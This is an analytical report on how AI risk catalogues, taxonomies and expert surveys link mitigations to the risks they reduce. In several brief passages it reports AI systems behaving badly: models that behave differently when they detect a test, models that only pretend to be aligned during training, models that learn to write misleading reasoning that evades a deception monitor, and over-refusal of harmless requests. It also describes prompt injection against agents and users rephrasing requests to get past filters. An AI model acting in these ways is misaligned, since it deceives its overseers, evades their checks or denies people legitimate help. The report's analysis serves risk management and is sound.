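Each entry in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues has a type (risk source or risk management measure), a title and a description, but no field for the risk that a measure addresses. The catalogue groups entries under headings, beginning with stages of a system's life, such as training and deployment, and ending with areas of impact, such as bias and the environment. Readers infer which risks a measure addresses from its place in the catalogue and its description.

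This works well in the section on training. One risk source is adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model. A sticker on a stop sign, for instance, may make a self-driving car misread it as a signal to accelerate. The next entry is a measure, adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs and train the model to respond to them correctly. The entry after that is a new risk source, which is that a model trained this way can become less robust on unfamiliar data as training continues.

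The sequence then repeats with robustness certificates, which are proofs that a model will withstand attacks up to a certain size. Gipiškis and colleagues list these as an experimental measure. Their next entry is another risk source, because an attacker who knows the limits of the guarantee can design an attack that falls just outside them. A link table would show two ticks for these defences but would have no place for the new weaknesses, which the loose arrangement records.

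In other places, position is misleading. The section on the environment has one risk source, the high energy consumption of large models, and three measures: more efficient models, disclosure of energy use to authorities, and electricity from low-carbon grids. The section on cyberattacks has four risk sources and the section on weapons has two, but neither has any measures. A reader who counted measures by section would wrongly conclude that Gipiškis and colleagues found no measures for weapons risks.

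According to the description of the weapons risk, filters on a model's inputs and outputs can sometimes help, although users can get around them by rephrasing their requests. The catalogue also lists relevant measures under other headings, such as the training against malicious modification that the MIT team could not classify. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that some items belong in several categories, and they intended the headings to help readers search. They left out advice on when to use a measure so that writers of regulations could decide that separately.

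Saeri and colleagues nevertheless coded this catalogue as explicit. Many of its measures name a risk only in their titles or descriptions, which is closer to the study's definition of an implicit link. Moving its 83 entries to the implicit group would reduce the explicit share from 65% to 55%, so that share is sensitive to how this one document is coded.

### Defences tied to attack techniques

Security specialists often link a defence to something more specific than a risk. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, which the American non-profit updates regularly. It links mitigations to techniques, meaning particular things that attackers do, and groups the techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, such as gaining access to a system or stealing data. ATLAS was not among the 13 documents in the MIT scan.

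One of the mitigations, AML.M0030, concerns AI agents, which are systems that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. An agent may read a web page with hidden instructions and obey them as though they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. MITRE recommends restricting the agent's tools once it has read untrusted material, for example by asking the user to confirm each action. In the entry, MITRE also classifies the mitigation as technical and assigns it to the deployment stage.

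The data behind ATLAS stores each link between a defence and an attack technique as a separate record. A 2024 copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes the defence "Passive ML Output Obfuscation", which makes a model's answers less precise so that attackers learn less from them. Its entry has several links of the type "mitigates", tagged "almost-certain", a term from a standard vocabulary for expressing likelihood. The tag more plausibly expresses confidence that the defence applies to the technique than a success rate, since the entry gives no test results that would support a success rate.

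Linking a mitigation to an attack technique makes its claimed effect easier to test, because a security team can carry out a known attack with the mitigation switched on and then off. A link to "privacy and security" is harder to test directly because the term covers too many different events. But ATLAS includes only what attackers do. If a bank's model unfairly rejects applicants without an attacker's involvement, ATLAS has no technique to link a mitigation to.

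MITRE gives each technique a maturity level of feasible, demonstrated or realised, but gives mitigations no such level. A reader can therefore see whether an attack has happened in practice, but not how well the recommended defence has worked. MITRE also notes that attackers can prepare some attacks offline, which makes those steps hard to mitigate, so a technique may have few defences because it is hard to defend against rather than because of an oversight.

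Several of these catalogues include red teaming, and the risks linked to it depend heavily on how each one records them. Eisenberg and colleagues link their red-teaming control to eight risk scenarios, the most of any control in the library. NIST mentions red teaming in GV-4.1-002, an action on measuring risk tagged for weapons and for parts supplied by other companies, and in GV-3.2-002, an action on staff roles tagged for human-AI interaction, information security and bias. MITRE added an entry for red teams in July 2026 and advises each team to choose the attack techniques that matter for its own system. Merging these records would connect red teaming to most of the risks on any list.

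### Newer risk libraries

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is an online catalogue that has become a source for other libraries. Eisenberg and colleagues built their list of scenarios from the Atlas, the MIT Repository and NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. They cite a similar Atlas entry for 19 of the 50 scenarios and a similar Repository entry for 29, and many scenarios have both.

"Lack of training data transparency" is one of the scenarios taken from IBM. If a developer keeps poor records of its training data's sources, other people may be unable to explain the model's behaviour or trace a copyright problem to its origin. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the scenario's possible consequences, who would be affected and what contributes to the risk, and link it to CONTROL-009 on documentation. When libraries borrow from one another in this way, a user who wants to know who made a claim has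 to trace the risk and its link to a control separately.

Credo AI, where Eisenberg and his co-authors work, has since built a larger library, the one that draws on the MIT taxonomies. According to *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026), it contains more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios in 16 categories and more than 100 controls. It links each regulation to the risks it addresses, each risk to the controls that mitigate it, and each control to the legal requirements it satisfies. The 2025 framework connected laws to risks through the controls, whereas the direct links in the new library let a user look up which risks a law addresses before choosing any controls.

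Eisenberg and colleagues merged their draft controls to keep the 2025 list short, which left some controls very broad. The longer list allows more specific controls, and so more specific links, but it also creates more than 8,000 possible pairs of scenario and control to consider, compared with 2,100 in the earlier framework.

The Credo AI library also lets practitioners vote on whether a control mitigates a risk in practice and rate how hard it is to carry out. The votes add to each link the opinions of people who may have used the control, but those who choose to vote may differ from those who do not.

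### Matching one document to another

Compliance specialists produce tables, often called crosswalks, to show a company that follows one set of rules how much of another set it has already covered. These tables are easy to confuse with links between mitigations and risks. NIST report IR 8477 gives a method for making them, which treats each provision as a set and records whether one set equals another, is a subset or superset of it, intersects with it, or has no relationship to it.

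The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* applies this method to NIST's guide to generative AI. It pairs the guide's suggested actions with controls from the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls for security, privacy and AI. For example, it pairs action GV-1.2-001, which is to document the origin and history of training data and generated content, with control AAT-01, which is to have transparent and effective policies on managing AI risks. The table records the relation as "intersects with" and does not name a risk.

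NIST tags the action with data privacy, information integrity and intellectual property. Combining the two records does not show that AAT-01 also addresses intellectual property. The two provisions overlap because both cover transparent policies about AI. A company could have a good general policy on AI risk and still keep no record of where its training images came from, and that record is the part of the NIST action that bears on copyright.

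A subset relation would be a safer basis for carrying over the tags. If a control includes everything that a NIST action demands, an organisation that carries out the control in full also carries out the action, so the action's tags can reasonably apply to the control. The tags would still record only NIST's view that the action is relevant to those risks. The method compares what two texts require of an organisation, and two provisions could require exactly the same things without either reducing any risk.

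### The AI Risk Navigator

Michaels and colleagues in the MIT group launched the AI Risk Navigator in April 2026 so that users could compare risks, incidents and governance documents without consulting several separate databases. The web tool uses the 24 risk subdomains as a common index to the group's collections. The page for false or misleading information, for example, has a definition, a few main findings, and the relevant part of each dataset.

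Michaels and colleagues describe the result as "co-location rather than synthesis". If a page shows a hundred incidents beside twenty laws, the reader learns only that somebody placed them all in the same subdomain. The laws may apply to a different country or kind of system from those involved in the incidents.

The comparison also has limits. Each incident is assigned only one risk domain, even though many involve several. A scam that used stolen personal data, for example, might appear under fraud but not on the privacy page. The governance documents come disproportionately from the United States, so a subdomain with few documents may be well covered by laws elsewhere. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge both problems and considered them when choosing which comparisons to display.

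Mitigations are harder to fit into this design, because they lack the subdomain labels that risks, incidents and governance documents share. To link the 831 mitigations to the right risks, somebody would have to label each one or decide which types of mitigation address which subdomains. Deciding by type would take much less work, but the broad types would again match almost every subdomain.

Michaels planned to add new datasets and improve the site before systematically mapping the two taxonomies to each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's August 2026 guide to its main resources, written for AI assistants, does not include this mapping. In November 2026, the initiative's *About Us* page still described the mitigation taxonomy as a shared language for matching responses to risks, but did not list a finished set of matches. The August guide instructs AI assistants answering questions about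 reducing risks to separate the mitigations from evidence about whether they work.

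## Why it is hard to say which risks a mitigation reduces

Even if the MIT team labelled all 831 mitigations with risk subdomains, it would still have to decide which labels were right. A mitigation's name and description are rarely enough to decide this, because its effect also depends on how the harm happens and on what else the organisation does.

### Tests and reports need a response

A red team of biologists might check, before release, whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Their tests don't change the model, so the risk falls only if the company acts on what they find. If, to use invented figures, the team finds a dangerous ability 90% of the time and managers act on the finding half the time, the exercise prevents at most 45% of dangerous releases. Better biologists could raise that figure to at most 50%, while more responsive managers could raise it to up to 90%.

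This difficulty affects a large part of the MIT catalogue, because four of its types mainly produce information: testing and auditing, post-deployment monitoring, risk disclosure and incident reporting. In the 2025 paper by Saeri and colleagues, these types hold 251 entries, or 30% of the total. Incident reporting, like testing, reduces risk only if someone responds. When a bank documents a fraud that used a cloned voice, its customers become safer only if the bank changes how it checks callers.

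Tests can also miss risks. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that a red team's results can change with its membership, its instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools. They warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Some models behave differently when they detect a test.

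Gipiškis and colleagues count such false negatives among the greatest challenges in assessing AI risks, because a company may wrongly conclude that a model is safe to release. Acting on a finding is also expensive. They say a red-teaming exercise may take hundreds of hours and delay a launch, so a company will be tempted to move its staff to product work. At worst, it may try to look safe instead of managing the risk, which is known as "safetywashing".

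Some developers try to decide in advance how they will respond to test results by making if-then commitments. A developer might promise to strengthen security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed such a threshold. They add that outsiders have done little so far to check whether developers keep these commitments. Still, marking testing as a mitigation for weapons risk is easier to defend for a company with such a commitment than for one without, although a catalogue would mark both the same way.

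### Mitigations that serve many risks

Bengio and colleagues list nine practices for mitigating risks from general-purpose AI, including acceptable use policies, access controls, continuous monitoring and staged release. They say these are designed to "support risk mitigation for many different risk types simultaneously". The types are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms to society at large such as disruption of the labour market. A table linking the nine practices to the three risk types would have a tick in all 27 cells, so it would not help anyone choose between the practices.

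Whistleblower protection, which appears in a companion list of governance practices, is hard to link to specific risks because it reduces whatever risk an employee happens to notice and report. In one company that may be a leak of customer data, and in another a falsified safety test. Since nobody can name the risk beforehand, it would be wrong to tick no risks for this mitigation in a table, but ticking all of them would overstate its effect.

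A full row can also hide large differences. One of the nine practices is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that others still work if one fails. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that such layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks. For example, a developer can use several filters to stop a model from giving users a bomb recipe, but those filters will not help a town whose main employer has automated its call centre.

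### Risks by subject, mitigations by cause

Risk domains such as "misinformation" group harms by subject, but mitigations act on causes, and one cause can lead to harms in several domains. Customer identity checks, for example, make it harder for a malicious stranger to access a capable model. Such access can lead to weapons, cyberattacks or scams, which the MIT Repository divides between two subdomains. Both subdomains also include harms with other causes. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement. Identity checks would not stop such an attack.

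One type of risk can have several causes. A recruitment program may score women lower because it learned from biased hiring decisions, or because an employer instructed it to. Rebalancing the training data may remove the learned bias, but it will not stop an employer who wants to discriminate.

Chin proposes describing risks by seven dimensions and attaching mitigations to those dimensions. For example, one dimension is whether somebody intends the harm. Chin attaches identity checks and stronger model security to intentional harm, and clearer accountability and analysis of past failures to unintentional harm. Weapons and cyberattacks differ on only one dimension, whether a human or an AI acts, which helps explain why the same mitigations keep appearing for both.

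The dimensions do not remove the difficulty. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. For environmental and geopolitical risks, three of the seven dimensions have the value "variable", which gives no guidance on measures. Some of the attached measures are also as broad as the labels they would replace. For harm from a system that fails at its task, the only suggested measure is to create trustworthy AI.

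### The same mitigation in different hands

The hospital that uses AI to diagnose skin cancer could have a doctor check every negative result. A dermatologist with time to examine the patient may catch many of the cancers that the model missed, but a tired junior doctor who sees only the model's result may just confirm it. This tendency to trust a system more than it deserves is called automation bias, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a limit on human oversight in general. So two hospitals could truthfully report the same mitigation and get very different results.

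A mitigation's effect also depends on who uses the system. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, including many spoken in the Global South. Safety training that works well in English may therefore protect Swahili speakers less.

A developer's customers can unintentionally weaken a mitigation. Many companies adapt a general model by training it further on their own data. Gipiškis and colleagues report that this can make the model more likely to produce harmful output, even when the data is harmless. The developer's safety training may therefore have reduced the risk in the model it sold, but not in the version a customer releases to the public.

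### When mitigations overlap

Two mitigations that each work well may achieve little more together than either does alone. In this example, which uses invented numbers, fraudsters can misuse a company's model by two routes. On route A, they open accounts and use the company's own service. On route B, they run a stolen copy of the model on their own computers. Without mitigations, the company expects 100 units of harm a year, 80 from route A and 20 from route B, where a unit might be a million dollars of losses.

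Access limits, here identity checks, halve the harm from route A but do not reduce the harm from route B, which leaves 60 units. The company then adds monitoring, using software that watches how customers use the model and cuts off suspected fraudsters. Monitoring alone would also halve the harm from route A, but its effect on top of the access limits depends on which fraudsters it catches.

| Mitigations in place | Route A | Route B | Total harm |
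|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Access limits only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Access limits, plus monitoring that independently halves what remains of A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Access limits, plus monitoring that catches the same cases | 40 | 20 | 60 |

If monitoring catches only clumsy fraudsters whom the identity checks would have turned away, the company has paid for monitoring that prevents no additional fraud. In the best case, monitoring would catch exactly the fraudsters who pass the checks, and the total would fall to 20. A manager who added up the two separate effects, at 40 units each, would always expect this best case. A link table has two ticks under fraud in all of these cases. Both mitigations also act on route A, so adding more like them would never bring the total below 20.

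Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it matters whether safety techniques fail together when a company relies on many layers of them. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail at the same time, all ten will fail in 10% of cases, so ten layers are no better than one.

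Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with human intentions against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the cheaper techniques, which train a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or under a weaker system's supervision, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. A developer that used all three could list three mitigations for misalignment but have little more protection than one would give. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails more frequently, provided that it fails under different conditions. They call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning rather than experiment, so nobody yet knows how strongly the failures are correlated in practice.

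### Mitigations that create risks

Some mitigations reduce one risk and increase another. A website may use an AI filter to remove sexual images, but Gipiškis and colleagues note that such filters can rate pictures of women as more suggestive than similar pictures of men. The filter may then hide posts from businesses run by women. This mitigation would reduce toxic content but increase discrimination. The MIT Repository puts both risks in the same domain, so a link table that used only its seven broad domains would record both effects in a single cell.

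Safety training can have a similar side effect. Gipiškis and colleagues describe models that refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model might, for example, refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

A mitigation can also make it harder for a company to tell whether the mitigation is working. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of deception. Bengio and colleagues consider such monitoring an effective way to spot flaws. But if developers also train a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it may learn to produce misleading text, and the monitor will then miss the deception. A table linking mitigations to risks would therefore need to record harmful effects as well as helpful ones.

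### How far people agree on the labels

People also disagree about which risk a text describes. In a 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues used a language model to label passages from company documents. To check the labels, human reviewers independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.

The reviewers first decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

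kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree on about half the passages. If two reviewers agree on 80% of passages when chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Between pairs of human reviewers, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, which would correspond to agreement on roughly 72% to 86% of passages if chance agreement were 50%.

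The reviewers then decided which of the 24 risks each passage described. Saeri and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both people chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. One of their examples is a passage from Intel that mentions bias, misinformation, phishing emails and social engineering. They labelled it with discrimination and fraud. A reader who added false information because of the word "misinformation" would share two labels out of three, for a similarity of 0.67. Mean similarity between human reviewers was lower, at 0.48 to 0.64.

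The language model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, or better, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 and a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.51 to 0.76, so automation does not explain the disagreement. These figures are for coding single passages. For the published results, a human reviewer looked at all the evidence on each company before deciding.

The reviewers only had to recognise a risk that a company had mentioned. Somebody who links a mitigation to risks also has to judge whether the mitigation reduces them, which seems harder. But company prose is often vague, and a well-written mitigation may be easier to label. Until researchers measure how often people agree on links, it is safest to treat a link table made by one person as that person's judgement.

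### Linking to risk sources

One remedy is to link each mitigation to the risk source it acts on instead of to a broad risk. If a developer adds images of darker skin to its training data, the link would go to "too few dark-skinned patients in the training images". A coder can check that link from a description of the mitigation, without knowing how many cancers the added images will help to catch. This should reduce the mismatch between subjects and causes, and probably some of the disagreement between coders.

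Linking a source of risk to a harm does not establish how much the source contributes to that harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI capabilities in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They regard the ability to write malicious software, for example, as a source of risk and not a risk in itself. A model's score on a test of that ability is only one input to an estimate of the risk, which also depends on who would attack, whom they would target and how the harm would come about.

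Removing one source may also achieve nothing if another can take its place. Engineers examine this with fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and trace it back through causes joined by "and" or "or". Removing either of two causes prevents a harm that needs both, but if either is enough to produce the harm, both must be removed. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. On one branch, AI produces convincing fakes and human overseers fail to detect them. Other branches include a platform's algorithms amplifying the content. Better detection would block the first branch but not the others.

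### Modelling the pathway to harm

A fuller remedy is to write down the whole path from cause to harm and mark where each mitigation acts. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) does this with fault trees for AI systems far more capable than people, to evaluate particular ways to reduce the risk. Chin does it for six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict, and traces each from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences.

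In Chin's biological scenario, the hazard is a biological design tool that a malicious person uses to design, produce and release a dangerous agent. Developers can act early in the path by limiting what the tool can do, while later measures make a pandemic less likely or less severe. In the environmental scenario, more efficient data centres come early in the path, and clean energy and carbon removal come later. In the geopolitical scenario, AI developers can do little because the useful measures concern relations between states. A pathway therefore shows where a mitigation acts and who would have to apply it, which a tick cannot show.

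Bow-tie diagrams present the same information more simply. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive mitigations go between the causes and the event, and mitigations that limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, the event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Red teaming and limits on computing power are on the left, and shutdown protocols and incident response are on the right.

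*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, asks developers to diagram the causes of a risk they have tried to mitigate and to name the controls that prevent each cause from leading to the risk. A developer who answers "red teaming" must then explain which cause it addresses, which a table linking risks to mitigations does not require.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow-tie diagrams to AI developers because the diagrams are quick and focus on controls. But they warn that the diagrams can oversimplify and often only record what people already know. Some would also help attackers, for instance by showing how a company protects its model, so the company would have to keep them secret and a public catalogue could not include them.

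Pathway models handle several of the earlier difficulties well. An analyst can add "managers act on the finding" as a step after a test, and can see when two mitigations block the same route and leave another open. The models are less useful for estimating how much a mitigation reduces a risk, because that requires numbers. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for estimating risk in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, combines bow-tie diagrams with the expected rate of threats and the probability that each barrier works. These rates and probabilities can change with the circumstances, and accounting for more circumstances makes the estimate more realistic but takes more work.

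For advanced AI, those numbers mostly do not exist because, according to Touzet and colleagues, there is little historical data, realistic tests are impractical, and the steps in a path affect one another. For example, attackers learn from their failures, so a model that treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one succeeds. Experts can supply estimates instead, but Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust precise-looking numbers too much.

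Pathways are also too numerous to list. Chin's models cover one scenario for each risk and include no probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to enumerate every harm and recommend looking for bottlenecks instead. A mitigation at a step that many pathways share can reduce several risks even if nobody has described them all. Looking for such steps seems the most practical use of the method for a catalogue, although an analyst can still miss a path that avoids the bottleneck.

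### Recording the type and strength of a link

An easier improvement is to replace the tick with a short record of how the mitigation is supposed to work. The entries below are illustrative.

| Mitigation | What it acts on | How it works | What it depends on | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Access by ill-intentioned strangers | Blocks the route | Attackers not using other people's accounts | Shutting out legitimate users |
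| Red teaming for help with weapons | Dangerous ability that nobody has noticed | Supplies information | The developer repairing or withholding the model | False reassurance |
| Filter for sexual images | Harmful pictures reaching users | Blocks the route | Equal accuracy for men and women | Hiding harmless pictures of women |
| Emergency shutdown procedure | Damage after a failure | Limits the impact | Staff noticing the failure quickly | Loss of a service that people rely on |

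Such a record separates mitigations that act directly from those that only supply information, and it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Filling it in also takes more judgement than ticking a box, so coders might agree with each other even less.

A further column could rate the strength of each link, but no single rating would be right for monitoring in the fraud example. Monitoring removes 20 units of harm when added to access limits if it works independently of them, and none if it catches the same cases. Raters would therefore have to specify which other mitigations are already in place. The MIT taxonomy has 23 types of mitigation, which form 253 pairs, so recording how each pair combines for each of the 24 subdomains would take 6,072 judgements. Combinations of three or more would take far more. Rating strength for one organisation at a time is more realistic, since an organisation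 knows which mitigations it already has.

### Do general mitigations need links?

Some readers may conclude that general mitigations don't need to be linked to individual risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some support. It states that the practices it lists can mitigate a range of risks, including some unexpected ones, which a table cannot list in advance. A company that paid only for mitigations linked to a named risk might cut the ones that protect it from unexpected risks. Matching 831 mitigations to 24 subdomains would also take nearly 20,000 judgements, and the company study suggests that coders would disagree on many of them.

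Saeri and colleagues' main reply in that study is that, without a link to a risk, an outsider cannot tell what a mitigation involves in practice or whether it is adequate. A company that reports "continuous monitoring" may be watching for server failures, fraud, or users who express suicidal thoughts. Each requires different software and staff, and a company that is good at one may ignore the others.

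The case for linking mitigations to specific risks is strongest for testing, monitoring and filters, because somebody has to decide what these will look for. A company can report that decision without working through all 24 subdomains. The case is weaker for whistleblower protection and incident response, which are valuable partly because they do not depend on predicting the problem. A company could instead link these to a function, such as bringing hidden problems to light or stopping a faulty system, and test how well they perform it, for example by timing how long staff take to shut a system down in a drill.

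## Evidence on how much mitigations reduce particular risks

The MIT mitigation database does not record how well a mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. Evidence on these questions comes mainly from surveys of experts and experiments on single mitigations. Surveys can cover many risks at once, but they collect opinions rather than measurements. Experiments usually measure something easier to observe than the risk itself.

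### Rating measures against named risks

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of this kind, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. The 2023 survey of 50 safety practices had asked about advanced AI in general, without distinguishing between risks. Three of the six researchers behind the 2024 survey work at the Future of Life Institute, whose comparison of AI companies is also in the MIT database.

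Uuk and colleagues took four risks from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, for instance by cyberattacks; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias and discrimination. Experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They could also answer that they did not know, or that the science was too immature for anyone to carry out the measure reliably. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

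The measure with the most support was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% of experts agreed would work, depending on the risk. Risk assessments and outside audits before deployment also had strong support, and nearly two thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten choices. Few experts doubted that the measures were feasible. Identity checks on customers drew the most doubt, but only 9% thought that nobody could yet do them reliably.

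Uuk and colleagues recommend prioritizing eight measures. The table shows the lowest and highest level of agreement for each across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on a model's inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 |
| Risk limits, set by an outside body, that trigger an immediate halt | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62% | 87% | 25 |
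| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Governance structures focused on risk | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% | 9 |

Most experts agreed in all 32 combinations of measure and risk. Ticking every cell where a majority agreed would therefore fill the whole grid, so the percentages are more informative. Agreement on whistleblower protections varies least across risks, by 9 percentage points (about seven people out of 76), as one would expect of such a general measure. Agreement varies most on filters, which have to look for something specific.

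### Which measures suit which risks

The experts' written comments help explain the differences. For example, experts thought harmlessness training, which rewards a model for avoiding harmful answers, could reduce bias and offensive language but would do less about weapons, because determined users can get around it. Several experts thought unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, could work against weapons and cyberattacks, where there is particular knowledge to remove. Many doubted that it would help with bias.

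Several experts considered risk assessments before deployment more useful for concrete risks, such as help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, than for diffuse effects on democracy. They thought safety drills, in which a company rehearses its response to an emergency, suited sudden crises but were of little use against slow developments.

Respondents raised doubts about whether many of the measures would reduce risks to democracy, but this may partly reflect which measures the survey included. In June 2024, Uuk and colleagues tested a longer list of 37 measures on 15 people attending a conference. Labels for AI-made content and restrictions on deepfakes were among the five lowest-rated measures, and neither appears in the final 27. One participant called labels "narrowly useful" because people with bad intentions can use open-source models instead. But the trial asked how well each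 measure would reduce systemic risks as a whole, so a measure that helps mainly with faked political content was bound to score poorly. Leaving out such measures may have made risks to democracy look harder to reduce than they are.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The percentages show the share of experts who agreed, not how much they expected a risk to fall. If 90% of experts believed that one measure would cut a risk by 1%, and 50% believed that another would cut it by half, the first measure would get the higher rating.

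Uuk and colleagues also told participants to imagine each measure as a legal duty that companies carried out well and a capable regulator enforced. This effectively assumes that developers act on audit findings. They acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures, and that agreement is not endorsement, since the experts did not weigh the costs. Some participants wanted more detailed scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen. Without these, people rating the same measure against the same risk may have imagined different attackers.

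The sample is another weakness. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and 76 completed the survey, only 8% of them from industry. The results combine all 76 experts' ratings for all four risks, so most ratings of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from people who specialise in other areas. Only 12 of the experts specialised in those risks, and only 8 in critical infrastructure.

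### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries for more quantitative judgments about the 24 subdomains of the MIT Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

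The experts rated only the risks they knew about, unlike those in the earlier survey. As a result, the number of experts for each risk ranges from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that runs the project, told experts to use the highest level that applied.

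Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The first scenario includes whatever they were doing in 2025, so the difference between the two reflects only additional action.

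The researchers then worked out two figures for each risk: the average chance of catastrophic harm, and an average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of the second calculation. If an expert assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic, then the average severity is:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

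### How far the ratings fell

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Under pragmatic mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. The estimate was 12% for environmental harm, for dangerous capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment.

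These are estimates of remaining risk, and readers should not put too much weight on which five are on the list. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference point for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold. AI systems pursuing their own goals came to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, two points below power centralisation. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12% to 25%.

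Average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. These falls differ by at most 0.17 points, so they barely separate the risks. The same fall can also result from very different changes. An expert could lower the average by 0.44, the median fall in the study, by moving 11 of the 100 points from catastrophic to negligible harm or by moving 44 points down one level.

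The chance of catastrophic harm varies more. The table below covers seven risks. The figures for environmental harm and the lower figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. This trade-press article attaches some of the study's other results to the wrong risks, so these figures are less certain than the rest. The last column is recomputed from the first two and is approximate.

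| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |

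In percentage points, the experts' estimates fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about 10 points each, and fell by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for environmental harm fell least of the seven risks in the table, by about 5 points. The last column is a fairer comparison because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The estimates for four of the seven risks fell by 43% to 47% of their original value, so the experts may simply have cut each of those by a little under half, whatever the risk.

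The two risks at the ends of the table differ more clearly, but both results call for caution. For competitive dynamics, a scenario in which organisations and governments make sensible efforts to reduce risks almost assumes that the race between developers has eased, so the question almost guarantees a large fall. The small fall for environmental harm depends on the opinions of about 34 people, and a comment from one of their colleagues gives a plausible reason for it, which is that large models and the infrastructure behind them will go on consuming energy.

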